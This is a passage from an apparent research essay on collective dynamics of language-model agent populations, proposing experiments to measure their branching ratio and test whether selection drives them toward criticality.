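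For comparison with a real automated system, *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) estimated a branching ratio of about 0.80 for market data from CME, a futures exchange. That would mean clusters of five messages on average. Like other estimates from Hawkes models, this one may be too high, and it does not show why the ratio has that value.

### Experiments that could settle it

None of the published experiments on language-model agents discussed here both applies selection and separately locates the boundary between order and chaos. Three kinds of test would fill most of that gap.

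Researchers would run two copies of a population that differ by one message, adapting the two-copy method from the model of learning agents, which changes one action. In each round, they would count how many agents newly make a different decision. If that count is multiplied by a constant factor from round to round, the factor is σ. The population has to run on the researchers' own hardware, because commercial services can give different answers to identical inputs. Researchers should also compare decisions instead of wording, since two agents can phrase the same choice differently. In the model of learning agents, the method recovered known ratios to within about 0.035, so it could distinguish 0.8 from 1 but could not reliably distinguish 0.98 from 1.

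*Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents* (2026) scores simulated agents by how closely their cascades match the exponents of a critical branching process. Matching exponents don't prove that a system is at a critical point, so varying the population size gives a stricter test. Below the critical point, cascades have a typical upper limit of about 2/(1 − σ)² actions, which is 200 at σ = 0.9 and 20,000 at σ = 0.99. As the population increases from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 agents, the largest cascades should stop growing if σ is 0.9 and keep growing if the population is critical.

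An experiment could test the effect of selection by comparing a population that copies its best agents with one that copies agents at random, at the same rates of change and replacement. Each version would be run from both an orderly and a chaotic starting state. If selection moves agents to the edge of chaos, only the populations that copy their best agents should converge on σ ≈ 1, and they should do so from both sides. Researchers could also charge the agents' operators different shares of the losses. The throughput model predicts that cutting the share from 100% to 25% halves the distance between σ and 1. If agents are instead drawn to the edge in general, that distance should not depend on the share.

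Simulating large populations of language models takes a lot of computing power. Itkin replaces each agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred to a few thousand real answers, so a laptop can simulate the population. His method also screens out patterns that agents with no behaviour of their own would produce, which is a useful check on any claimed sign of criticality. But errors in the formula can build up near the critical point, so researchers would still need real language models for the runs closest to σ = 1.
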